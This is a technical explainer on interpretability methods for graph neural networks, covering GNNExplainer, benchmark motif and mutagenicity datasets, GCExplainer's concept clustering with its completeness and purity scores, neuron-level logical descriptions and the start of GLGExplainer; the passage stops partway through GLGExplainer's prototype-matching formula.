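# Concept-based, counterfactual and generative explanation methods for graph neural networks

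## Graph neural networks and what GNNExplainer left unanswered

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule, the papers and citations in a citation network, or the people and ties in a social network. A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions about graphs by repeatedly combining each node's representation with those of its neighbours. Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a compound is toxic, for example. Like other neural networks, a GNN does not give reasons for its predictions. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method for explaining them, which highlights the part of a graph that supports a single prediction. The method is still in use, and *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) applies it to fraud. Concept-based, counterfactual and generative methods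 answer questions that this highlighting leaves open.

### Message passing

Two matrices describe a graph with n nodes. The adjacency matrix A is n × n, with a 1 in row i, column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers per node; in a molecule, the row usually encodes the chemical element. Each layer of a GNN performs one round of message passing, which combines each node's current numbers with those of its neighbours and transforms the result. The new list of numbers for each node is its embedding at that layer.

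The best-known version of this step is the graph convolution of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the embeddings at layer l, starting from H⁽⁰⁾ = X. Ã is A with 1s added on the diagonal, so each node's update includes its own embedding. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of Ã, and dividing Ã by the square root of D̃ on both sides keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating the rest. W⁽ˡ⁾ contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

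Take a chain of three atoms, N–C–C, with a single feature that is 1 for nitrogen and 0 for carbon. With the self-connections added, the row sums are 2, 3 and 2, and the normalised matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.500 & 0.408 & 0 \\ 0.408 & 0.333 & 0.408 \\ 0 & 0.408 & 0.500 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the weight is 1, W and ReLU change nothing. Multiplying the matrix by the features (1, 0, 0) gives (0.500, 0.408, 0). The middle carbon's value now depends on the nitrogen next to it, but the far carbon's does not. A second round gives (0.417, 0.340, 0.167), so the far carbon's value now depends on the nitrogen too.

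Information travels one edge per layer, so a node's embedding in an L-layer network depends only on nodes at most L edges, or hops, away. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph that feeds a node's prediction its computation graph. Nothing outside the computation graph can affect the prediction, so an explanation can leave the rest of the graph out.

In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node from that node's final embedding. Kipf and Welling used this approach to sort the 2,708 papers of the Cora citation network into seven classes after training on 20 labelled papers per class. In graph classification, the network pools all the node embeddings into one, for example by averaging them (0.308 for the chain above). It then predicts a single label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

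### How GNNExplainer finds a subgraph

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph G_S of the computation graph, with node features X_S, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S\big)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals zero when the network puts all its probability on one class. The network is already trained, so H(Y) is constant and the task reduces to finding the subgraph on which the network is least uncertain.

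Trying every subgraph is impractical because a molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion subsets of bonds. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a soft mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much the edge contributes to message passing, and adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent. In practice, it minimises the loss −log P(y | masked graph), where y is the class the network originally predicted. The loss is 0.11 if the network still gives y a probability of 0.9 on the masked graph, and 0.69 if that probability is 0.5. The loss specifies y because minimising entropy alone would also reward a subgraph on which the network confidently predicted another class.

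This loss alone does little to remove harmless edges, so Ying and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the mask values, which favours small explanations, and another that pushes each value towards 0 or 1. A second mask selects node features. It replaces hidden features with values drawn from the data instead of zeros, because zeroing a feature that is already near zero would change little, even if the feature matters. After 100 to 300 optimisation steps, the method discards edges with low mask values and keeps a connected piece of what is left. The user receives a small subgraph, a weight for each edge and a short list of features.

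The result is a factual explanation, a part of the input that is enough to keep the prediction. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) likewise describes the objective as capturing sufficiency. The explanation is also local, because it concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a class or a dataset. Finally, it is post-hoc, which means it is computed for an already trained model. A model's architecture can instead produce a built-in explanation along with its prediction.

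Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, kept GNNExplainer's objective but trained one small network, PGExplainer, to predict each edge's mask value from the embeddings of the nodes it connects. Because all graphs share this network, PGExplainer can explain a new graph without optimising again, which makes it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

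### The standard test data

To check an explanation, researchers need to know the correct one. Ying and colleagues therefore built artificial graphs containing motifs, small subgraphs that determine the labels. Luo and colleagues added the BA-2Motifs dataset, and the usual benchmarks also include two datasets of molecules.

| Dataset | Task | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Node | One graph: a random base of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
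| Tree-Cycles | Node | One graph: a binary tree with six-node cycles attached | In a cycle or not |
| Tree-Grid | Node | One graph: a binary tree with 80 three-by-three grids attached | In a grid or not |
| BA-2Motifs | Graph | Random base graphs, each with one motif | House or five-node cycle |
| MUTAG | Graph | 188 nitro compounds | Mutagenic or not |
| Mutagenicity | Graph | 4,337 molecules | Mutagenic or not |

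"BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for generating random graphs in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The published descriptions of these datasets are slightly inconsistent. Luo and colleagues give BA-2Motifs 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their statistics table. Ying and colleagues describe 80 cycles in Tree-Cycles, but the usual count of 871 nodes fits a 511-node tree with 60 cycles.

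The artificial datasets also differ a good deal in difficulty. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2022), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, trained three-layer networks on three of them and measured the average size of the neighbourhood on which a prediction depends. The average was 19 nodes in Tree-Cycles, 31 in Tree-Grid and 304 in BA-Shapes. In BA-Shapes, an explainer has to pick the six edges of a house out of about 1,100.

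Ying and colleagues scored explanations by how well the edge weights separated motif edges from the rest. GNNExplainer beat their gradient-based and attention-based baselines by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid. A high score shows that an explanation agrees with the rule the designers built into the dataset, but the trained network may not follow that rule. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the motifs reasonable approximations of the ground truth.

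The two molecule datasets, MUTAG and Mutagenicity, are easy to confuse. Both record whether a compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that the original MUTAG has only 188 molecules. Mutagenicity is a separate collection of 4,337, which average about 30 atoms each according to *MAGE* (2024). Ying and colleagues, and later Luo and colleagues, used the larger set but called it MUTAG, so a result "on MUTAG" can refer to either.

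A nitro group (NO₂) is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, often attached to a ring of carbon atoms. *Extended Functional Groups (EFG)*, a study of chemical substructures, lists nitro groups among those over-represented in mutagenic molecules, whereas carboxylic acids appear to lower mutagenicity. GNNs can learn the same associations. In a mutagenicity model described in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, nitro and amino (NH₂) groups raised the predicted toxicity of an example compound and a carboxyl group lowered it.

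An explanation that highlights NO₂ therefore looks right on the larger set, but it proves much less on the original MUTAG. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, describes all 188 molecules in that dataset as nitro compounds, 125 of them highly mutagenic and 63 weakly mutagenic or non-mutagenic. The presence of NO₂ alone cannot distinguish the two classes, although the number of nitro groups or their surroundings might.

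Researchers have not agreed on whether carbon rings belong in a correct explanation of a mutagenicity prediction. When GNNExplainer highlighted a ring together with NH₂ and NO₂, Ying and colleagues counted all of it as correct. Luo and colleagues counted the ring as a mistake, because rings occur in mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules alike, and took only NO₂ and NH₂ as the true motifs. Rings do occur in both classes, but this does not establish which features a network uses. Chemists recognise the *aromatic* nitro group, which is attached to a ring, as the toxic pattern, and a network could well respond to that combination. NO₂ and NH₂ are also not the only relevant groups, since chemists derived 29 substructures linked to mutagenicity from these 4,337 molecules, according to *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*.

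### Where the highlighted subgraph falls short

GNNExplainer explains one prediction at a time. Running it on the Mutagenicity dataset yields 4,337 separate subgraphs, and someone then has to work out what they have in common. Ying and colleagues proposed an extension that picks a reference example near the average embedding of a class, aligns the other explanations to it and takes the median as a prototype of the class. They tried it on ten examples per class and wrote that the problem needed more research. A median suits a class whose members share one pattern, so it is a poor fit for molecules that can be mutagenic for any of 29 reasons.

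The user also has to limit the size of the explanation. Ying and colleagues set the limit to the true size of the motif for the artificial graphs and to 10 for the real ones, where no true size is known. The explanation includes irrelevant edges if the limit is too high and misses part of the pattern if it is too low.

The third gap is that the subgraph does not identify what would change the prediction. Ying and colleagues remark that a node or edge whose removal sharply lowers the predicted probability makes a good counterfactual explanation, but their objective favours subgraphs that preserve the prediction and does not include a removal test. Lucic and colleagues tested removal by deleting the edges that GNNExplainer had selected, as many as the true motif contains, and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. It did so for 55% of nodes in Tree-Cycles, 35% in Tree-Grid and 82%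 in BA-Shapes. They acknowledge that GNNExplainer was not designed to find counterfactuals. Such a result can arise when a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the label "mutagenic", so deleting the highlighted one does not change the prediction.

Even as a factual explanation, the subgraph has weaknesses. The network was not trained on edges with fractional mask values such as 0.4, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues warn that these values can introduce new evidence. They also removed the 30% of the input that an explainer ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell, where a larger fall is better. On BA-Shapes, the fall was 0.293 for GNNExplainer and 0.188 for a random choice. On BBBP, a set of real molecules, it was 0.106 for GNNExplainer, slightly worse than the 0.121 for a random choice.

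Later theory in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) accounts for some of this behaviour. The paper proves that for a one-layer linear network, GNNExplainer keeps exactly the edges that raise the predicted class's score. Edges that lower the score get a value of zero, the same as edges that have no effect. In one experiment, a network had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to those produced by simply keeping the edges with a positive gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 would be a perfect match). On a harder task with a four-layer network, the similarity was 0.85. The proofs cover simple networks and treat edges one by one, so they do not fully carry over to the models that chemists use. They do suggest that a quick gradient calculation can find much of what the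 mask optimisation finds. The paper also describes the state of the art in explaining GNNs as unclear.

### Three further questions about one classifier

Suppose a trained GNN labels a molecule mutagenic and GNNExplainer highlights a nitro group. A chemist may then want to know whether the network represents nitro groups similarly wherever they occur, and which other patterns it treats this way. Concept methods search the whole dataset for such recurring patterns, called concepts. GCExplainer, for example, finds them by clustering node embeddings. Most concept methods give global explanations. Some are post-hoc, while others build the concepts into the network, which must then base its predictions on them.

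The chemist may instead want to alter the molecule, and so need the smallest change that would make the network classify it as harmless. A counterfactual explanation provides this kind of answer: a small change to the input graph that alters the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic and colleagues, searches for one by deleting edges. The change need not involve the same atoms as a factual explanation, which identifies what suffices for the original prediction.

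Finding the smallest change to a graph requires a measure of size, such as graph edit distance. This is the minimum number of node or edge additions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one graph into another. Replacing the nitrogen in the N–C–C chain with oxygen is one edit, so the distance between N–C–C and O–C–C is 1. Joining the two ends of the new chain to form a triangle is a second edit, so the triangle is at distance 2 from the original. The house motif is a square with a fifth node as its roof. Deleting the edge directly under the roof leaves a five-node cycle, so the two motifs that define the classes of BA-2Motifs are one edit apart.

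Counting edits can mislead for molecules. Nitrobenzene, with hydrogens left out, is a ring of six carbons with one nitro group attached. Removing the group takes six edits (three atoms and three bonds), while cutting the bond that attaches it takes only one. But that single edit leaves the group disconnected from the ring, and the result is not a molecule that anyone could make.

Finally, the chemist may set individual molecules aside and ask what the network's ideal mutagen looks like. Generative methods answer by building a new graph G that maximises the predicted probability of a chosen class c:

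$$G^* = \arg\max_G P\big(f(G)=c\big)$$

where f is the trained network. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, introduced this approach for GNNs, with a generator that adds one edge at a time. A generated explanation graph of this kind is global and belongs to no particular input. It also need not resemble any real molecule.

In this literature, "generative" also describes methods that train a generator to produce counterfactuals. The generator takes a molecule and returns an altered version that the classifier labels differently. Because the output shows what to change in that particular molecule, these methods belong with the counterfactual family, even though they may work much like XGNN internally.

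## Concepts found by clustering a network's node representations

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) looks for common patterns directly in the embeddings of a trained network, instead of comparing GNNExplainer's subgraphs one by one. If two atoms in different molecules have almost the same embedding, the network has treated them as the same kind of atom, and comparing their surroundings may show why. GCExplainer groups such nodes across the whole dataset and shows the user a few from each group. Its explanations are global and post-hoc.

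### How GCExplainer works

The method needs a trained GNN and a dataset, and has five steps:

1. Run the dataset through the network and record every node's embedding at the last message-passing layer.
2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with the k-means algorithm.
3. Treat each cluster as one concept.
4. Take the five nodes nearest the centre of each cluster and draw each one with all the nodes within n hops of it.
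5. Have a person study the drawings and adjust k and n until the patterns make sense.

K-means starts with k centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. This keeps the following sum low, where hᵢ is the embedding of node i and μⱼ is the centre of cluster Cⱼ:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert h_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

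The user sets k and n. A larger k splits the nodes into finer groups, while n affects only how much of the graph each drawing shows.

To explain a prediction for a single node, the user looks up the node's cluster. To explain one for a whole graph, the user counts how many of the graph's nodes fall into each cluster. In one Mutagenicity molecule with 53 atoms, 6 of the 30 concepts occurred, and the most common covered 33 atoms. The drawings of that concept showed a row of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached.

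Magister and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms, agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN. On BA-Shapes, both tended to group the nodes of one particular house, whereas k-means grouped nodes in the same position across different houses, which is what a global explanation needs. The researchers had listed eight positions they expected to find, such as the top of a house or a bottom node on the side where the house joins the base graph. K-means recovered at most five of the eight from the raw embeddings and six from compressed ones. The other algorithms recovered none, but they also produced different numbers of clusters, so the comparison is not quite even.

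GCExplainer takes its overall design from ACE, a method for image classifiers introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019). ACE cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, passes each segment through the network and clusters the resulting representations with k-means. GCExplainer uses nodes and their neighbourhoods instead of segments. It doesn't need to cut up the graph, because message passing has already combined information from each node and its neighbourhood.

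GCExplainer omits ACE's last step, which scores how important each concept is to a class. A concept's importance score is the share of the class's images for which shifting the network's activations slightly towards the concept raises the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues checked the ranking by deleting concepts from images. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected.

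### Completeness and purity

Magister and colleagues judge a set of concepts by two scores. Completeness is the accuracy with which the concepts alone predict the labels. For node classification, let c(i) be the cluster of node i and yᵢ its label. A decision tree D learns to predict the label from the cluster number on the training nodes, and the score is its accuracy on the set of test nodes T:

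$$\text{completeness}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[D(c(i))=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The tree's only input is the cluster number, so its accuracy is highest when it predicts each cluster's most common label. If a cluster contains 90 middle nodes of houses and 10 bottom nodes, the tree labels all of them "middle" and gets 10 wrong. A single cluster for all of BA-Shapes would score about 0.43, because 300 of the 700 nodes belong to the base graph.

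Purity measures how similar the drawings for one concept are, using graph edit distance (GED). Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, spell out the calculation. It compares the drawing nearest the cluster's centre, g₁, with the next two, g₂ and g₃:

$$\text{purity}(C)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{GED}(g_1,g_2)+\mathrm{GED}(g_1,g_3)\big]$$

A lower purity score is better, despite the name, and 0 means that the three drawings are identical. If g₂ has one extra node joined by one extra edge (two edits) and g₃ matches g₁ exactly, the purity is 1. Graph edit distance is slow to compute on large graphs, so GCExplainer excludes drawings with more than 15 nodes from the score.

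### BA-Shapes in full

The network for BA-Shapes has three message-passing layers with 20 units each and classifies 95.6% of the test nodes correctly. Magister and colleagues varied both settings:

| k | Completeness | Purity, n = 1 | Purity, n = 2 | Purity, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

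Magister and colleagues recommend k = 10 clusters and n = 2 hops. Completeness supports this choice of k, since it rises sharply between 5 and 10 clusters and does not improve after that. Purity supports the recommendation much less. Three of the other eight combinations have better purity scores, and k = 15 with n = 3 has a perfect one. They describe n = 2 as the favourable setting for every k, but n = 3 scores better at k = 15. The perfect score may be an artefact of the size limit, because the average excludes any drawing with more than 15 nodes, and a three-hop drawing often includes a large piece of the densely connected base graph.

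The better argument for n = 2 is that a two-hop drawing always shows the whole house, because every node of a house is within two hops of every other. A one-hop drawing leaves out part of the house, and a three-hop drawing surrounds it with irrelevant nodes.

The same thing happened with Reddit-Binary, a dataset of discussion threads in which nodes are users and edges are their replies. At k = 20, the purity was 2.056 for n = 1 and 9.000 for n = 2. Magister and colleagues still preferred n = 2, because the one-hop drawings were too simple to distinguish experts answering questions from users reacting to a topic. They conclude that the two scores are "insufficient" for choosing k and n and that the user has to decide. They did not test whether different users would settle on the same concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues did run such checks for ACE. They asked 30 people to pick the odd one out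 among six image segments, and the participants chose correctly 99% of the time.

In BA-Shapes, an edge joins each house to the base graph. At k = 10, the clusters separate house nodes on the same side as this edge from those on the far side, which the labels do not. GNNExplainer's local explanations would not have shown that the network makes this distinction across the whole graph.

The finding is real, but the network may not have learned the distinction for any purpose. The house node attached to the connecting edge has one more neighbour than its counterpart on the other side, so message passing gives the two nodes different inputs from the first layer on. Their neighbours in the house receive different inputs one layer later. The embeddings will therefore differ unless training removes the difference.

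### What completeness measures

Magister and colleagues report one completeness score for each of seven datasets. One of these, BA-Community, joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, each combining a node's community with its position. Another, BA-Grid, consists of three-by-three grids attached to a random base graph.

| Dataset | k | Completeness | Model accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
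| BA-Shapes | 10 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | 30 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 10 | 0.965 | 0.957 | 3.100 |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |
| Reddit-Binary | 30 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |

The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. Its abstract gives an average completeness of 0.753, but the seven values average 0.891. A table in the appendix also swaps two of the accuracies, giving 0.990 for BA-Grid and 0.952 for BA-Community. The swap matters little for BA-Community, whose completeness is far below both accuracies. For BA-Grid, it reduces the gap between completeness and accuracy from 0.048 to 0.010.

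In four of the seven rows, completeness is higher than the accuracy of the network being explained. On BA-Shapes the difference is only one node in a test set of about 140, but on Reddit-Binary it is nearly seven percentage points. Magister and colleagues take a score above the model's accuracy as a sign that the set of concepts is complete. But an explanation that captured the network perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes, so it would score exactly as high as the network. The decision tree can score higher because it learns from the true labels. When the network misclassifies a node in a cluster of mostly "middle" nodes, the tree can still classify it correctly.

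This form of completeness therefore measures how much information the clusters contain about the *labels*. Training and testing the tree on the network's own predictions would come closer to measuring how well the clusters explain the network's behavior.

The original definition kept the network in the calculation. In Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, the score is

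$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big]-a_r}$$

Here v(x) records how strongly each concept is present in the input x, and g is a small trainable function that converts these values back into activations. The function h is the trained network from that layer to the output, f is the full network, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. The label y is still the true one, but the concepts have to act through the network's upper layers, so information that those layers ignore cannot raise the score, whereas a decision tree can use it.

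Yeh and colleagues' formula also corrects for chance, which affects how to interpret some of GCExplainer's scores. Magister and colleagues write that the Mutagenicity concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, but with two classes, guessing already gets 50%. Subtracting 0.5 from both completeness and the network's accuracy gives a ratio of 0.213 / 0.369, so the concepts recover about 58% of the network's advantage over guessing.

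The completeness score is also flawed on the two datasets that label whole graphs, because GCExplainer's tree predicts a molecule's label from the concept of one of its atoms, although the label may depend on several. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) points this out and replaces the single concept with a count of how often each concept occurs in the graph. (GLGExplainer also combines concepts into logical rules.) With this count-based definition, a standard graph convolutional network had a completeness of 72.5% on Mutagenicity, against an accuracy of 75.6%. The gap is much smaller than GCExplainer's, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the network was different and its concepts came from an added layer instead of k-means.

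Even when concepts are counted, completeness does not measure the network's behaviour. In one of Magister and Liò's tests, a network had to sort graphs into three classes by the number of star shapes they contain. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, scored 33.3%, no better than chance, but its concepts had a completeness of 54.7%. Its representations held information about the answer that its predictions did not reflect.

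A high completeness score does not guarantee readable concepts. On BA-Grid, agglomerative clustering reached a completeness of 1.000 at the first layer, but Magister and colleagues rejected the algorithm because the drawings from its clusters on that dataset were mixed and hard to interpret.

### Encoding a pattern and using it

A network encodes a pattern if its embeddings differ depending on whether the pattern is present, and it uses the pattern if that difference affects its output. GCExplainer analyzes only the embeddings, so it can provide evidence that a network encodes a pattern but not that the network uses it.

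The networks in the GCExplainer experiments make the distinction easy to state, because each ends in a linear layer. For node classification, the score of class c is

$$s_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$$

where h is the node's embedding and w_c and b_c are learned weights. If two nodes' embeddings differ by d, their scores for class c differ by w_c · d. Suppose that middle nodes near the connecting edge have the embedding (4, 1), those on the far side have (4, 3), and the weights for "middle" are (1, 0). Both kinds of node score 4. K-means could easily put them in separate clusters, and a user would see two distinct concepts, but the difference between them has no effect on this score. If the other classes also have a zero weight in the second position, the network encodes the side of the house without using it.

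Clustering can also miss a difference that the network uses. For example, if two nodes have embeddings (4, 0.1) and (4, −0.1) and the weights are (0, 50), the network gives them opposite scores, 5 and −5. K-means is still likely to put them in the same cluster, because their embeddings are only 0.2 apart.

Something like this probably explains the poor result on BA-Community. The network classifies at least 95% of the nodes correctly with a linear layer on top of the embeddings, so the embeddings must separate the eight classes, but thirty clusters predict only 67.8% of the labels. Magister and colleagues suggest that nodes from the base graphs dominate the clusters, but house nodes outnumber them 800 to 600, and one of the clusters mixes the tops and bottoms of houses. Given the network's accuracy, the clustering is the more likely cause of this mixture, though the researchers read it as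 a sign that the network does not separate the positions well.

The number of nodes in a cluster also does not show whether the network uses the concept. Magister and colleagues propose measuring a concept's contribution to a class by the share of the class's nodes that belong to the concept. In the 53-atom molecule, this makes a row of carbons and hydrogens the dominant concept, and they call that pattern indicative of the prediction. But carbon and hydrogen are the most common atoms in almost any organic molecule, whatever its label. ACE's deletion test would be one way to check whether the pattern affects the prediction.

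The Mutagenicity clusters are also hard to connect with known chemistry. One contained rings from both classes of molecule, while two others each contained rings from a single class. The nitro group (NO₂) appeared in only one drawing of one concept. This may be partly due to the choice of layer. In a three-layer network designed to pass concepts between nodes, Magister and Liò found a clear NO₂ concept at the second layer but not at the third. They suggest that the third layer's wider neighbourhood obscures such a small group. A method that clusters only the last layer would have missed it. Clustering after pooling does not easily solve the problem, because averaging all the nodes blurs the patterns. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this blurring with a purpose-built network in *Subgraph Concept Networks*.

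The drawings also add some uncertainty. Magister and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that an n-hop drawing includes every node in range, whether or not it influenced the embedding. They consider searching for the largest subgraph that all the examples share, but reject this because it would take too much computation. If n is smaller than the number of layers, the drawing may also leave out nodes that influenced the embedding.

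### Concepts in single neurons

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) look for concepts in the individual positions of an embedding, which they call neurons. Each neuron has one value, its activation, at every node of every graph. They try to find a short logical description of the nodes where a neuron's activation is high.

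The search starts from a list of simple properties that the researchers write for each dataset. For molecules, these include "is oxygen", "is next to nitrogen" and "has three neighbours". The algorithm scores each property and its negation against the neuron, keeps the ten best, extends them with "and" or "or", and repeats. Let T be the set of nodes where the activation aᵢ exceeds a threshold, and C the set of nodes that fit the description. For one graph, the score is

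$$\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C\cup T|}\times\frac{\sum_{i\in C\cap T}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The first factor is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets, which measures their overlap. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls inside the overlap. A perfect match scores 1. The algorithm averages the score over all graphs and picks the threshold that gives the highest average.

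Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at the nitrogen of a nitro group, 4 at each of the two oxygens and 0 at every other atom. With a threshold of 3, the description "is oxygen" matches T exactly, but it covers only 8 of the 10 units of activation, so it scores 0.8. The longer description "is oxygen, or is nitrogen next to oxygen" scores 1 with a threshold of 1, so the neuron counts as an NO₂ detector.

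Mu and Andreas developed the approach for image and language models. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), they did not check whether the descriptions reflect how the model works. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) still uses the same basic method, scoring logical descriptions by IoU.

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer on MUTAG. One neuron responded to carbon rings, another to NO₂, and a third to any part of a molecule that was neither. Neurons that responded to rings typically contributed much more to the prediction than those that responded to NO₂. This makes sense if the data are the original MUTAG, where the presence of NO₂ does not separate the classes.

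On IMDB-Binary, where each graph links actors who appeared in films together and the label is the genre, many neurons had a perfect score, and their descriptions involved only a node's number of neighbours. One neuron responded to nodes with at most seven neighbours and favoured "action", while another responded to nodes with at most five and favoured "romance". The network apparently distinguishes the genres partly by small differences in group size, which someone inspecting highlighted subgraphs one by one would probably miss.

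Unlike GCExplainer, this method can connect a concept to the output. The networks add up each neuron's activation over all the nodes, and a linear layer turns the totals into class scores. If n_k is the total for neuron k, the neuron adds w_k^c n_k to the score of class c. Xuanyuan and colleagues define its importance as the variance of these contributions across the r classes, averaged over the graphs G in the dataset 𝒟:

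$$\text{importance}(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{D}}\mathrm{Var}\big(w_k^1 n_k,\ \dots,\ w_k^r n_k\big)$$

A neuron that adds 3 to the scores of both classes has an importance of 0, since it does not help the network choose between them. One that adds 3 to the first class and −1 to the second has an importance of 4. The researchers found that networks encode some patterns they make little use of. In the IMDB-Binary network, some neurons detected nodes with many neighbours and raised the scores of both genres. Other neurons matched a concept well but contributed little to any prediction.

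Deleting a neuron and measuring the change in output can understate the neuron's importance. The MUTAG network contained at least three neurons that detected NO₂ in slightly different ways. If one is deleted, the others may keep the prediction unchanged even if the network depends on NO₂. Xuanyuan and colleagues rejected deletion as a measure of importance for this reason.

They also found that longer training made neurons harder to describe. MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs (passes through the data) had the same test accuracy, but neurons in the 100-epoch network had clearly better matches, and scores generally fell with training time. Magister and Liò looked for the same effect on Tree-Cycles and found it only in the first layer, where the completeness of the concepts dropped sharply after about 1,500 epochs. Magister and Liò used a different score and a different type of network,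 so their result is weak evidence either way.

The main limit of the neuron method is that its descriptions fit the most important neurons only loosely. Across ten networks each for MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, these neurons typically had match scores of around 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider this good enough for an explanation, but the weight w_k applies to everything the neuron responds to, including what the description doesn't cover. If a neuron labelled "carbon ring" has a score of 0.5, its large contribution to "mutagenic" may come from rings or from whatever else activates it.

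## Logical rules built from concepts

A list of concepts does not yet explain a decision, because two networks can combine the same concepts in different ways. Suppose a mutagenicity classifier represents nitro groups (concept A) and carbon rings (concept B), and a chemist runs three molecules through it. The predictions depend on the rule that the network follows:

| Molecule | Nitro group (A) | Ring (B) | Rule "A and B" | Rule "A without B" | Rule "A or B" |
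|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Mutagenic | Harmless | Mutagenic |
| 2 | Yes | No | Harmless | Mutagenic | Mutagenic |
| 3 | No | Yes | Harmless | Harmless | Mutagenic |

GCExplainer could find the same two concepts in all three networks, but the chemist also needs the rule that combines them. Breaking the ring in molecule 1 changes the prediction to "harmless" if the network requires both A and B, but doesn't change it if either one is enough.

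Three predictions may also be too few to identify the rule. If the network labels only molecule 1 mutagenic, the rule may be that both concepts must be present, or that they must be either both present or both absent. These rules give different predictions only for a molecule with neither concept, and the chemist has not tested one.

Rule-based explainers search for a Boolean formula for each class that reproduces the network's predictions across a whole dataset. The formula combines concepts using "and", "or" and "not". These explanations are global and post-hoc.

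### How GLGExplainer builds a formula

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, introduced the first such method for GNNs, GLGExplainer. It works in five steps:

1. PGExplainer, which predicts edge masks with one shared network, weights the edges of every graph. GLGExplainer drops the edges below a threshold. The rest fall into connected pieces, and each piece is one local explanation.
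2. A second, smaller GNN turns each piece into an embedding of ten numbers.
3. GLGExplainer compares each embedding with m prototypes, which are learned points in the same space, and assigns the piece to the nearest. Each prototype stands for one concept.
4. For each input graph, it records which prototypes the pieces matched. A graph with a house piece and a grid piece gets a 1 for both of those concepts and a 0 for the others.
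5. A small logic network learns to predict the GNN's output from these 0s and 1s, and GLGExplainer reads a formula for each class from the result.

In step 3, the match between an embedding e and prototype pᵢ is

$$d(p_i,e)=\mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\log\frac{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2+1}{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

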